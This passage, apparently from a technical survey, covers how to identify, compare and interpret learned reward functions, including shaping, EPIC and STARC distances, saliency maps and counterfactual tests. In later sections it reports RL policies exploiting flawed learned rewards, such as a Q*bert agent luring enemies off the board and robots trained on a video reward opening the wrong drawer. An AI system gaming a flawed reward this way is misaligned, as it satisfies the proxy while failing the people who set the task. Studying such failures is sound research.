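| Return of waiting in A forever | 0 | −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1 |

Going to the goal still beats waiting, but anyone who reads the shaped reward step by step would think that it punishes arrival.

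The potential has to be zero wherever a trajectory ends, because no later step subtracts it. With Φ(G) = −5, the step into G would be worth −5.5 and going there would return −4.15. Waiting would still return −1, so the ranking would flip.

With Φ(A) = 0.9 and Φ(B) = 1, both steps towards the goal have a reward of 0, while each step of waiting in A has a reward of −0.09. This version only penalises delay and never rewards reaching the goal. In all three versions, however, going to G is worth 0.9 more than waiting in A, because shaping preserves differences in return between trajectories with the same starting state. It does not preserve the rewards of single steps, so "arrival is punished" is true only of some versions.

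### What one demonstrator reveals

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom a demonstrator's policy leaves. They assumed a noisy demonstrator, similar to the maximum-entropy one, who wants a high return but also varied choices. Pick any policy π and any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then produces that policy with those values:

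r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the possible next states)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, λ sets how noisy the choices are, and v(s) is the value the demonstrator expects from s onwards. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy has only 300 independent numbers. It therefore leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the reward, one for each state.

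The freedom exists because a choice reveals only the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what comes later. A driver who often turns left may like the street on the left or some place beyond it. If v is zero everywhere, the reward is λ log π(a|s), which only restates how likely the driver is to take each action in each state. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to avoid learning this kind of reward.

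The type of data also matters. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains undetermined about the reward even with unlimited data, a correct model of the person and a known noise level.

| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations from a perfect demonstrator who uses every best action | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states visited, with rewards elsewhere only loosely constrained |
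| Demonstrations with maximum-entropy noise | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible outcomes of the same action |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Nothing, for steps that can actually happen |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the overall scale, and in some environments much more |

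Comparisons of fragments can distinguish a reward from its shaped version because they compare steps directly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge with the original A-B-G reward prefers the step into G over the step from A to B 73% of the time, while a judge with the shaped reward prefers the step from A to B 86% of the time. When comparing complete trajectories from A, each judge prefers going over waiting 71% of the time.

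Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. If a judge prefers Route B to Route A 95% of the time, an algorithm can infer how much higher B's return is, but if the judge always chooses B, it can infer only that B's return is higher. Inferring the size of the difference depends on the noise having the exact form that the algorithm assumes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely fit such models.

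Most of the ambiguity in the table is harmless to an engineer who only wants the best policy for the same environment. It matters more to people reading the reward, because they look at the values of individual steps, which can vary freely between equivalent rewards.

Moving reward between outcomes can also cause problems when the environment changes. Suppose a junction's light is green or red with equal probability. Rewards of 4 for green and 0 for red average 2, but so do 124.5 and −120.5. If engineers retime the light so that it is green 90% of the time, the averages become 3.6 and 100. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward consistent with the old environment can have any average in the new one, wherever the probabilities have changed. The problem arises only if the reward can depend on the outcome of an action, rather than just on the current state and action.

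### Several demonstrators

Observing the same preferences under different conditions can remove much of the ambiguity left by a single demonstrator. Suppose a second traveller has the same reward as the first but cares only about the next step (a discount factor of zero). At B, the original reward gives this traveller 1 for entering G and 0 for waiting, so the traveller enters. The shaped reward gives −1 for entering and −0.2 for waiting, so the traveller would wait. The second traveller's choice therefore shows which of the two rewards is correct, even though the first traveller behaves the same under both.

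Cao and colleagues proved that the behaviour of two demonstrators with the same reward determines that reward up to an added constant if their discount factors or environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition in terms of shaping. The reward cannot be identified if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same wrong reward.

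*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this condition into a test that a computer can run. The test counts how many independent linear equations the demonstrators' choices give for the unknown values v(s). For two demonstrators, the count must be one less than twice the number of states. The experiments used small tables of states whose true rewards were known. On a 100-state grid, two demonstrators who faced different amounts of random movement passed the test, and the algorithm recovered the reward up to a constant.

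They also found an ambiguity that adding more demonstrators cannot remove. Suppose the state includes the weather, which no one's actions affect. A bonus for sunshine would never alter a driver's choices, so no record of driving can show whether the driver's reward contains one. They tested this on a 400-state grid where wind pushed the traveller around. The reward stayed ambiguous, but observing four demonstrators under different wind patterns was enough to train an optimal policy for new wind patterns. An algorithm can thus predict behaviour correctly from a learned reward whose values may not match those of the demonstrators' actual reward.

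Hand-defined features can remove this ambiguity. In a standard economic model, a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls regardless of its choices. The model had 400 states, so the test required 799 independent equations, but observing two firms supplied only 552. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital stock and investment, the data identified the weights exactly, at +1, +1 and −1. A feature missing from the list would still distort these weights, as with the taxi drivers.

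### Keeping the whole set of rewards

An algorithm can keep every reward that the data allow, called the feasible reward set, instead of selecting one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build this set from several imperfect demonstrators. The method requires a declared limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls below the best possible return, and it discards any reward under which a demonstrator would exceed that limit. Each new demonstrator can therefore only shrink the set or leave it unchanged, and if the declared limits are correct, the true reward stays in it.

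The researchers' main test used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals and a known best policy. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The researchers measured how far the best policy scored below the maximum under the learned reward, so zero would mean that no policy scored higher. With their method, the shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted the demonstrators' mistakes as well as their skills.

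The same approach worked less decisively for a small language model that had to call arithmetic tools in the right order. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly. With all five demonstrators, the learned score ranked the correct answer above an answer with at most one error 75% of the time, up from 64% with one demonstrator. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant score would achieve.

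The set of rewards that explain the behaviour always includes a constant reward, so Kim and colleagues need a rule for selecting a more useful one. They maximize the difference in return between the demonstrators and a deliberately poor policy. They report that Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead select a reward from the centre of the set. These rules can select different rewards from the same data. The demonstrations support an explanation that holds for every reward in the set, but one that holds only for the selected reward may depend more on the selection rule than on the demonstrations. The experiments measured how well a reward ranks behaviour, not how closely it matches the true reward, so they did not test whether the selected reward is suitable for explanation.

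### Demonstrators of unknown rationality

All these results assume a known link between what demonstrators want and what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It models a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. We can observe only the behaviour, and any reward can explain it when paired with a suitable planner.

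Reversing the signs of the commuter's two weights also explains the driving, if we assume that the commuter always prefers the routes with the lowest return. The reversed reward favours near misses and penalises progress, but the commuter chooses the routes that score worst and so drives exactly as before. Unlike shaped versions of a reward, the original and reversed rewards rank the routes in opposite orders. Watching the commuter in more places may not help to tell them apart, because the reversed reward and preference together can make the same predictions everywhere.

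Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring simplicity does not rule out such explanations. They measured the simplicity of a reward and planner pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to that length. Even simpler pairs exist, such as a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward. A realistic description has to include the details of human bias, so it is probably longer. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

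It is trivial to prove that any reward can fit the behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann give only qualitative arguments for the conjecture that realistic explanations are longer. They also note that people routinely judge each other's preferences and often agree, so people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational. IRL needs such assumptions too, and the maximum-entropy formula is one of them.

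### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When researchers know the true reward, they can check a learned one against it without interpreting it. Comparing the raw numbers does not work, because the original and shaped A-B-G rewards differ at every step in the table but favour the same behaviour. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues addressed this with EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes the shaping from both rewards and then measures how closely they correlate.

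Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, give the formula for removing shaping. For a step from s to s', EPIC replaces the reward with:

C(s, s') = R(s, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for steps out of s, and M is the average over all steps. Shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), which lowers m(s) by the same amount, so subtracting m(s) cancels the change. The other two terms cancel the potentials of the next states.

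To apply this to the example, suppose any state can follow any other with equal probability, and every move from A or B into G has a reward of 1. The original and shaped rewards then both give −0.23 for the step from A to B and +0.47 for the step from B to G. EPIC converts the correlation ρ between two corrected rewards into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

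The averages in this calculation include jumps straight from A to G, which the traveller cannot make. EPIC is designed to ignore which moves are possible so that it does not depend on one environment, but this makes it a less reliable guide to the consequences of using the wrong reward. Skalse and colleagues measured those consequences by regret, the true return lost by choosing a policy because it scores better under the learned reward. They proved that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small regret relative to the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. There is a bound on regret based on EPIC distance, but it grows with the size of the reward numbers, which shaping can inflate without affecting what any policy achieves.

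Their replacement, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), also removes differences that come from moving reward between outcomes of the same action. It then rescales both rewards and measures the distance between them. A distance of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies identically. For other distances, they proved a limit in each direction:

worst regret ≤ U × (best return − worst return) × distance

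worst regret ≥ L × (best return − worst return) × distance

U and L are positive constants for a given environment. A small distance therefore guarantees a small regret, while a large distance means that some policy change that counts as an improvement under the learned reward would cause large regret.

Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, STARC's correlation with regret was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. It rose to 0.873 with a different way of measuring size. The guarantees cover only environments with finitely many states. On a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90, when it should have been zero. The distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target and 1.71 for the exact opposite reward. The estimates were in the right order, but their sizes were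 not informative, probably because noise could only increase them.

EPIC and STARC both need a second reward for comparison, and people who learn rewards from demonstrations usually do so because they don't have the true one. The measures can show that two learned rewards differ, but not what they differ on or which is right.

### Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, used shaping to make a single reward easier to read. If thousands of equivalent rewards exist, they reasoned, one should look for the simplest and show people that. Their method searches over potentials:

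choose Φ to minimize J(r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s))

The function J is low for rewards that a person can easily understand. The potential is a table for a small grid and a neural network for larger problems. The search adjusts the potential by gradient descent. It only requires evaluating the learned reward, so it works with any kind of network or training that produced that reward.

No formula captures everything that makes a reward easy to understand, so Jenner and Gleave suggest trying several costs and showing people the results of each. They tested two:

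- The sparsity cost is the average size of the reward, ignoring its sign. It favours rewards that are close to zero on most steps, so that a reader can concentrate on the few exceptions.
- The smoothness cost is the average change in reward from one step to the next. It favours rewards that drift slowly, so that a reader can follow the trend.

They also tried a logarithmic version of each, which puts less weight on large values, and found little difference on the grids.

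The A-B-G example shows that the simplest version need not be the most natural one. Over the two steps towards the goal and one step of waiting in each of A and B, the absolute values of the original rewards add up to 1, and those of the shaped rewards to 2.1. The lowest possible total is 0.19, for the version that gives no reward at the goal and penalises every delay. A search for sparsity would choose that version, even though most people would rather read "1 for reaching G". On a larger grid, the original reward can have the lower total, because the penalties would apply to many more steps.

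Jenner and Gleave's first experiments used 10 by 10 grids, on which they could draw the reward for every step. They wrote the rewards themselves, so they knew the correct answer. One reward was 1 at a goal in the corner and 0 elsewhere. They altered it with three kinds of shaping: one based on the distance to the goal, the same with its sign reversed, and one with random potentials. In each case the search recovered something close to the original. It also succeeded with a reward for following a diagonal path, which is a harder test of the sparsity cost because that reward is not sparse.

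The results were much worse for learned rewards. The researchers trained one set with AIRL, on demonstrations from a policy that was good at the task, and another on preferences generated from the true reward. Preprocessing made the goal somewhat easier to see in the preference-based rewards, but they were still very noisy, and neither version was easy to understand. The AIRL rewards differed even more from the true reward, and shaping could not remove the difference.

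They then moved to mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The task has infinitely many possible steps, so they plotted the reward over time during successful drives. They trained one reward network on preferences based on the true reward, and another on preferences based on a shaped version of it, to imitate people who give credit for partial progress. Preprocessing made both plots simpler, especially the second, but noise remained. The sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost here.

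### Is the remaining noise a real error?

Jenner and Gleave think it probably is, and they ran a control to support this. When they added shaping to the true mountain-car reward and preprocessed the result, the search produced simple curves without noise. With the two simpler kinds of shaping, it recovered the true reward exactly, up to a constant. The search could therefore remove shaping when nothing else was wrong, which suggests that what it left in the learned rewards was not shaping.

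Identifiability theory supports the same conclusion for the preference-based rewards. Unlimited comparisons of fragments would fully determine the reward on steps that can happen, so noise on those steps must come from limited data or imperfect training. But the control gave a less clear result with the most complicated shaping, where the search simplified the reward without fully recovering the original. Some of what remains in a learned reward after the search may therefore be shaping that the search failed to remove.

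A real error may also be harmless. The grid pictures show every possible step equally prominently, including steps that no sensible policy takes, and an error there may never affect behaviour. Assuming this is risky, though. The robots in Tien and colleagues' experiments did badly because training took them to states that the data barely covered. The preprocessed picture shows where a reward is irregular, but someone still has to check whether a trained policy would go there.

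Shaping can also be too wide a notion of "equivalent" for the purpose. The proof concerns the ranking of policies, but a real learning algorithm may never find the best one, and shaping can make the search easier or harder. A short-sighted algorithm would stop at B under the shaped A-B-G reward, just as the impatient traveller would, because the step into G looks so bad. People who read only the simplified version would expect the system to reach the goal. The equivalence also holds for only one discount factor, so a reader cannot rely on it if the new policy values the future differently.

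Shaping can also be too narrow, because it preserves the ranking of policies in every possible environment. Someone who will use a reward in only one known environment could allow more changes, such as moving reward between outcomes of the same action, and might find a simpler version. But that version could favour different behaviour if the environment changed, as in the example of the retimed traffic light.

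The best version of the reward to show also depends on how people will view it. A reward that is zero on most steps suits a plot of rewards over time. For saliency maps, which can highlight harmless changes, Jenner and Gleave suggest searching for an equivalent reward that depends on as few inputs as possible.

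## Can saliency maps show what drives a learned reward?

Tien and colleagues used a saliency map to find the mistake in their feeding robot's reward, which had only a short list of named inputs. When the input is an image, the map has a score for every pixel or patch. These scores are usually drawn as a coloured layer over the picture, and the viewer has to work out what a bright patch means.

Michaud and colleagues believed they were the first to apply neural network interpretability methods to reward functions. They drew two kinds of map, then tested what the maps suggested by giving the network hand-edited inputs.

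### Gradients, blurs and edited inputs

Gradient saliency is the derivative of the reward with respect to each input:

saliency of input i = |∂R/∂xᵢ|

The gradient saliency of input i measures how fast the reward changes when that input changes slightly and everything else stays the same. For a linear reward, it is the absolute value of the input's weight, which is the same in every state. For a network, it describes the reward only near one particular state. Suppose a reward penalizes driving within ten metres of the car in front. At thirty metres, a small change in the gap doesn't affect the reward, so the gradient is zero, even though the gap would matter a great deal if it shrank to less than ten metres.

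Images bring a further difficulty. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, point out that following the gradient tends to produce pictures that could never occur in reality, which makes gradient maps hard to read. They blurred one small region at a time instead, and measured how much the output changed:

edited image = original × (1 − M) + blurred copy × M

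saliency = ½ × (output for original − output for edited image)²

The mask M is highest at the chosen spot and fades to zero around it. If blurring a ball lowers the output from 1 to 0.4, the saliency at the ball is 0.18. An older technique covered the region with a grey square, but this adds edges that were not in the picture. Greydanus and colleagues remark that a grey square might raise a classifier's confidence that the image shows an elephant.

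Their maps explained game-playing policies and the policies' estimates of future reward. Michaud and colleagues applied the same blur to reward networks. They recommend gradients when individual inputs are meaningful on their own, as in a small grid where one pixel is the goal. Blurring suits large images, where an object covers many neighbouring pixels and no single pixel matters much, but the blur has to be about the size of the objects. Several more elaborate methods they tried, including integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM, performed poorly on their rewards.

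A counterfactual input is a state that a researcher makes up to tell two explanations apart, and it need not be possible in the environment. If one explanation predicts a reward of 1 and the other predicts 0, the network's output shows which is wrong. Each test takes some thought to construct, whereas a saliency map takes almost none, so Michaud and colleagues used maps to come up with hypotheses and then tested them with counterfactual inputs.

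### A reward for hidden goals

Michaud and colleagues first used an 11 by 11 grid in which an agent moves towards a goal block. The goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The reward network received greyscale images of the grid from before and after each step. They trained it by regression to reproduce the known true reward of each step in recordings of an expert policy, without human demonstrations or preferences.

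The environment's code finds the goal in the "before" image and checks whether the agent covers it in the "after" image. The gradient map did not fit that rule, because it showed that the network was sensitive almost entirely to the "after" image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule, which outputs 0 if a goal is visible and 1 otherwise. The two rules always give the same output in training, because the goal disappears only when the agent stands on it.

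They built three counterfactual steps to test the guess.

| Edited step | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere in the grid | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent reaching one of them | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent reaching one of them | 1 | A large negative number |

The first two results match the guess. The third refines it, because the network subtracts more from the reward when many goals are visible than when only one is. The gradient map displayed only the size of each effect, so a viewer could see that the goal's pixels mattered but not that a visible goal lowers the reward.

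A blur map might not have shown the rule at all. When the agent covers the only goal, no visible goal is left to blur, so the map for a network that followed the rule exactly would be nearly blank on the steps where the network outputs 1.

Michaud and colleagues then applied the learned reward to a world that always has goals in both corners. Its outputs were wrong throughout, at about 0 when the agent stood on a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. But a policy trained on it earned almost the same true return as one trained on the true reward. This is because an agent standing on one of the two goals hides it, so the learned reward is still higher there than anywhere else.

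Michaud and colleagues imagine a more harmful change, in which the agent deletes every goal by touching a certain object. An agent following the learned reward would go straight to this object, and its true return would be zero.

### The ball and the score display

The next experiments used two Atari games. In Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and in Seaquest the player steers a submarine and shoots at enemies. The reward network received the four latest greyscale frames, each 84 by 84 pixels. The researchers again trained it by regression on known rewards, which were 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise.

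On the blur maps, the ball was the most consistently salient region in Breakout, as one would hope. In Seaquest it was the score display, because Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same step as the reward. The network can therefore detect the reward from a change in those pixels, without distinguishing the digits. Breakout updates the display one step later, too late for the network to use it this way.

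To check this, the researchers removed the score from the screen without retraining the reward networks. The Breakout network kept outputting 0 and 1 at the right moments, while the Seaquest network's output became very noisy. They then trained policies in each version of each game and measured the true return.

| Game | Return when trained on true reward | Return when trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
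|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

The maps correctly predicted which network's output would change, but not which policy's return would fall more. The policy trained on the learned reward kept 76% of its former return in Seaquest, where the reward lost its main cue, but only 63% in Breakout, where the reward's output did not change. Returns also fell for policies trained on the true reward, which doesn't depend on the display, so something other than the quality of the reward was affecting these policies. Michaud and colleagues give a single figure for each case, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

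A saliency map reflects every change in output, whether or not it matters to a policy. Multiplying all rewards by a thousand greatly changes the output but leaves the best policy the same, and potential shaping can do this too. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states changes the output only slightly but could completely change the policy. Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because they pick up many irrelevant differences along with the major ones. They suggest that a better method might build on a measure such as EPIC, which ignores harmless differences between rewards.

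### What carries over to demonstrations

Gradients, blurs and edited inputs need only a trained network, so they work the same way on a reward from IRL. The results from networks trained by regression are harder to transfer. Michaud and colleagues expected regression on true rewards to give more faithful networks than learning from noisy human data, and were struck that even the regression networks had learned odd rules. That is a reason to expect odd rules from IRL too, but they would probably be different. Regression favours any cue that coincides with the moment of reward, whereas IRL favours any cue that distinguishes the demonstrator's behaviour from that of other policies, such as a high score on the screen.

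Saliency maps also become more ambiguous when the reward is learned from demonstrations. Regression determines the reward of every training step, but demonstrations leave shaping undetermined, so a region may be bright only because it affects a harmless shaping term. Counterfactual tests also become harder to check. In the gridworld, the researchers knew that a step with no goal should be worth 0. When nobody has written down the true reward, a person has to judge what the output should have been, and often can say only that one state should score higher than another.

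### The heat maps of T-REX

T-REX (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019, *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*) is somewhat closer to IRL, though strictly it is preference-based learning applied to demonstrations. It is designed to learn from poor demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train the reward network to give better-ranked trajectories a higher total reward. A reward that explains the ranking may lead to much better play than the demonstrations contain, which a reward that only explains the demonstrations can't do.

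In the main Atari experiments, the demonstrations were 12 playthroughs of each game by partly trained policies. Brown and colleagues ranked them by their true scores but did not give the network the scores. The network's input was four stacked frames, and they blacked out the score and the number of lives so that it could not simply learn to recognize, for example, how many digits the score had. Michaud and colleagues later recommended removing the score for the same reason.

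To make the heat maps, Brown and colleagues covered each three-by-three-pixel patch with the game's background colour and recorded the absolute change in reward. They did this for the frames with the highest and lowest predicted reward in each game. The table lists their interpretations of the maps alongside the true scores of policies trained on the same rewards.

| Game | Where the maps were brightest | Best demonstration | Policy trained on learned reward |
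|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Enemy ships and shots | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | Remaining bricks, with some weight on ball and paddle | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | Player's car, other cars, roadsides, odometer | 84 | 586.8 |
| Hero | Player's character, walls, an explosion | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | Ball, with some weight on the paddles | −6 | −2.0 |
| Q*bert | Various stairs, with no clear meaning | 800 | 32,345.8 |
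| Seaquest | Nearby enemies and the submarine | 600 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | Barriers and aliens | 600 | 1,032.5 |

Brown and colleagues concluded that the maps suggest the networks were learning relevant features. The scores make this look optimistic, because a plausible map was a poor guide to whether the reward was good. Pong has one of the most sensible maps, but its reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won. Hero's map also highlights reasonable objects, yet the policy scored nothing. The Q*bert map means little to a human viewer, but that policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed.

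A better use of a saliency map is to find features worth testing, as in the racing game Enduro. The researchers had hidden the bottom half of the dashboard to conceal the car's position in the race, but the odometer remained visible and was salient. It tracks progress much as a score does, so it is an obvious candidate for a shortcut, and hiding it would be the natural test.

In Breakout, the network of Michaud and colleagues was most sensitive to the ball, while the T-REX network was most sensitive to the remaining bricks. This is probably because they were trained on different tasks. The first network had to predict the exact step on which a point is scored, which requires following the ball, while the T-REX network had to tell better games from worse ones and could use the number of bricks left. T-REX also chose fragments from better games that started no earlier than the fragments they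 were compared with, which encourages rewards that rise as the game goes on. Two maps of the same game can therefore differ without either network being wrong.

The chosen frames were sometimes more informative than the saliency maps drawn over them. In Space Invaders, the frame with the highest predicted reward had no aliens left and all the barriers intact. No demonstration had cleared the screen, so this frame, unlike a highlighted patch on a barrier, shows that the learned reward extends sensibly beyond its training data.

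### From a bright region to a rule

People tend to infer more from saliency maps than where the network is sensitive. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers had used the maps to explain policies trained by reinforcement learning, and found 46 claims in 11 papers. In 40 of these, the researchers used the highlighted region to propose an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

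Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations of this kind. Breakout agents often knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it, and the tunnel lights up on the saliency map. If this happens because the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, moving the tunnel sideways should move the bright region with it. When the researchers shifted the bricks, and then the ball and paddle as well, the pattern changed. The brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

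In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, or replaced it with random numbers. These edits harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the score stayed about as salient in every case, so someone looking only at the maps would not have known that the agent's behaviour had changed.

These maps were of policies, and a reward network has no behaviour of its own to explain. But inferring a network's rule from a bright region involves the same reasoning in both cases, and it can fail for a reward network too. In the gridworld, the goal's pixels were bright, which is equally consistent with a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for seeing it. Atrey and colleagues edited the game's state and had the game render the frame, so the edited frames resembled the network's normal inputs. Blurring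 a patch instead creates an image that the game would never produce. Other researchers have automated the search for informative edits. For example, *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) generates whole trajectories for comparison.

Researchers still usually draw saliency maps for a few moments of one trained agent and look them over, according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which counts only two earlier studies that analysed maps systematically. Maps of camera images may also be uninformative. *SIR* (2026) applied Grad-CAM, which maps the regions that matter to a network's later layers, to a policy for a robot that closes a drawer. Over a whole attempt, the highlighted area covered nearly the entire image, and the researchers judged such maps useless for interpreting the policy.

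### Maps that barely depend on the network

A map can also look convincing while containing almost no information about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for this, and ran them on image classifiers:

- Replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The network now knows nothing, so a map of what it has learned should change drastically.
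- Shuffle the training labels and train a new network to memorize them. Its map should differ from that of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on it. Their maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. For a photograph of a bird, the outline stayed visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

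Michaud and colleagues cited these tests in support of their plain gradient maps. The tests show only that a map depends on the network, not that people will interpret it correctly. The results for particular methods are also less certain than they first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the images and the task. It modified the test to use images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On this version, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. The same design would suit reward networks, since a researcher can build a world in which only one of several objects affects the reward.

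Maps made by blurring need a similar check, because blurring an evenly coloured area doesn't change it, so the area comes out dark for any network, trained or random. Covering empty background with the background colour, as in the T-REX maps, has the same result. A dark background may therefore reflect the method rather than show that the reward network has learned to ignore the background. Drawing the same map for an untrained network would show how much of the pattern comes from the picture alone.

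### Edited images and videos

Recent tests of rewards that take photographs or video have relied more on edited inputs than on maps. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) examines networks that learned from human preferences to score computer-generated pictures, a setting where the true reward is unknown. The researchers changed attributes of the faces by measured amounts and recorded the scores. Four of the preference-trained networks gave higher scores to more attractive faces. One of the controls was CLIP, a network that matches images to text and was the starting point for many of these reward models. CLIP did not show the pattern, so the bias seems to come from the preference training. A saliency map could have shown that faces affect the score, but probably not which quality of a face does.

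A more worrying case comes from robotics, where the general-purpose networks Robometer and RoboReward-8B score a video of a robot against a written instruction. Robometer learned from comparisons between trajectories, and *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) describes RoboReward as learned from varied robot datasets. Neither was trained with IRL. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) distinguishes the two approaches by purpose, since IRL explains a demonstrator's behaviour, while a visual reward of this type directly scores progress on a task.

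Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained policies on both networks in a simulator that records the true outcome. They instructed the robot to open the middle of several drawers. Training on Robometer's score raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, a change within the margin of error.

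A saliency map of Robometer's reward would probably be bright around the gripper and the moving drawer, and a reviewer would probably find nothing wrong. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing the instruction. When the text named the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to videos of the robot opening the middle one. It had learned that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer.

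They also edited the video of each attempt by putting every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started and rendering the frames again. Robometer then scored the edited version. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while that of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. So most of the score for a wrong-drawer failure had come from the movement of the wrong drawer. Policies trained on the edited score improved about as much as those trained on the simulator's record, without a clear rise in wrong-drawer failures. On a physical robot, policies trained on the original score opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.8% for those trained on the edited score.

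Luo and colleagues also made some progress in predicting whether a flaw in the output will affect behaviour, which Michaud and colleagues could not do. Their rule is that a small amount of training makes an outcome more common if its average reward exceeds that of the attempts it could replace. Before training, wrong-drawer failures had an average reward of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so the rule predicts that these failures will increase, even though successes score slightly higher. The rule was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. It requires only recordings of the untrained policy and the reward's scores for them, but someone must first sort the recordings by outcome, and that person won't create a category for a mistake nobody has thought of.

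## Can contrasting trajectories or a simpler model explain a learned reward?

Michaud and colleagues found the hidden-goal rule in their gridworld reward with hand-made inputs, but only because somebody thought of testing a grid with no goal. An algorithm can also search for revealing comparisons. Another option is to fit a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, to the reward network's outputs and read that model instead. Both methods leave the reward network unchanged, and they risk giving readers a simple but wrong idea of it.

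### Two trajectories from the same state

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains a reward with pairs of short trajectories. Both start in the same state but continue with different actions, and the viewer sees the average reward per step for each. In the paper's illustration, a car receives +4 if it drives straight ahead and +2 if it swerves towards the other lane. A viewer could learn little from the +4 alone, but comparing it with the +2 suggests that the reward penalizes swerving, or perhaps being close to the other lane. Another pair could distinguish between those two explanations.

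The alternative trajectory is the counterfactual, because it shows what the agent could have done instead. Wehner and colleagues compare trajectories rather than edited states so that every example can actually happen and viewers can see what the reward encourages over several steps. But this restriction means the method could never have produced the grid with no goal, which does not occur in that environment.

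Any state allows a huge number of alternatives, and a viewer would learn nothing from most of them. The method therefore scores each pair on six criteria adapted from earlier work on explanations.

| Criterion | What it favours | How the algorithm measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A clear difference in reward | Absolute difference between the two average rewards |
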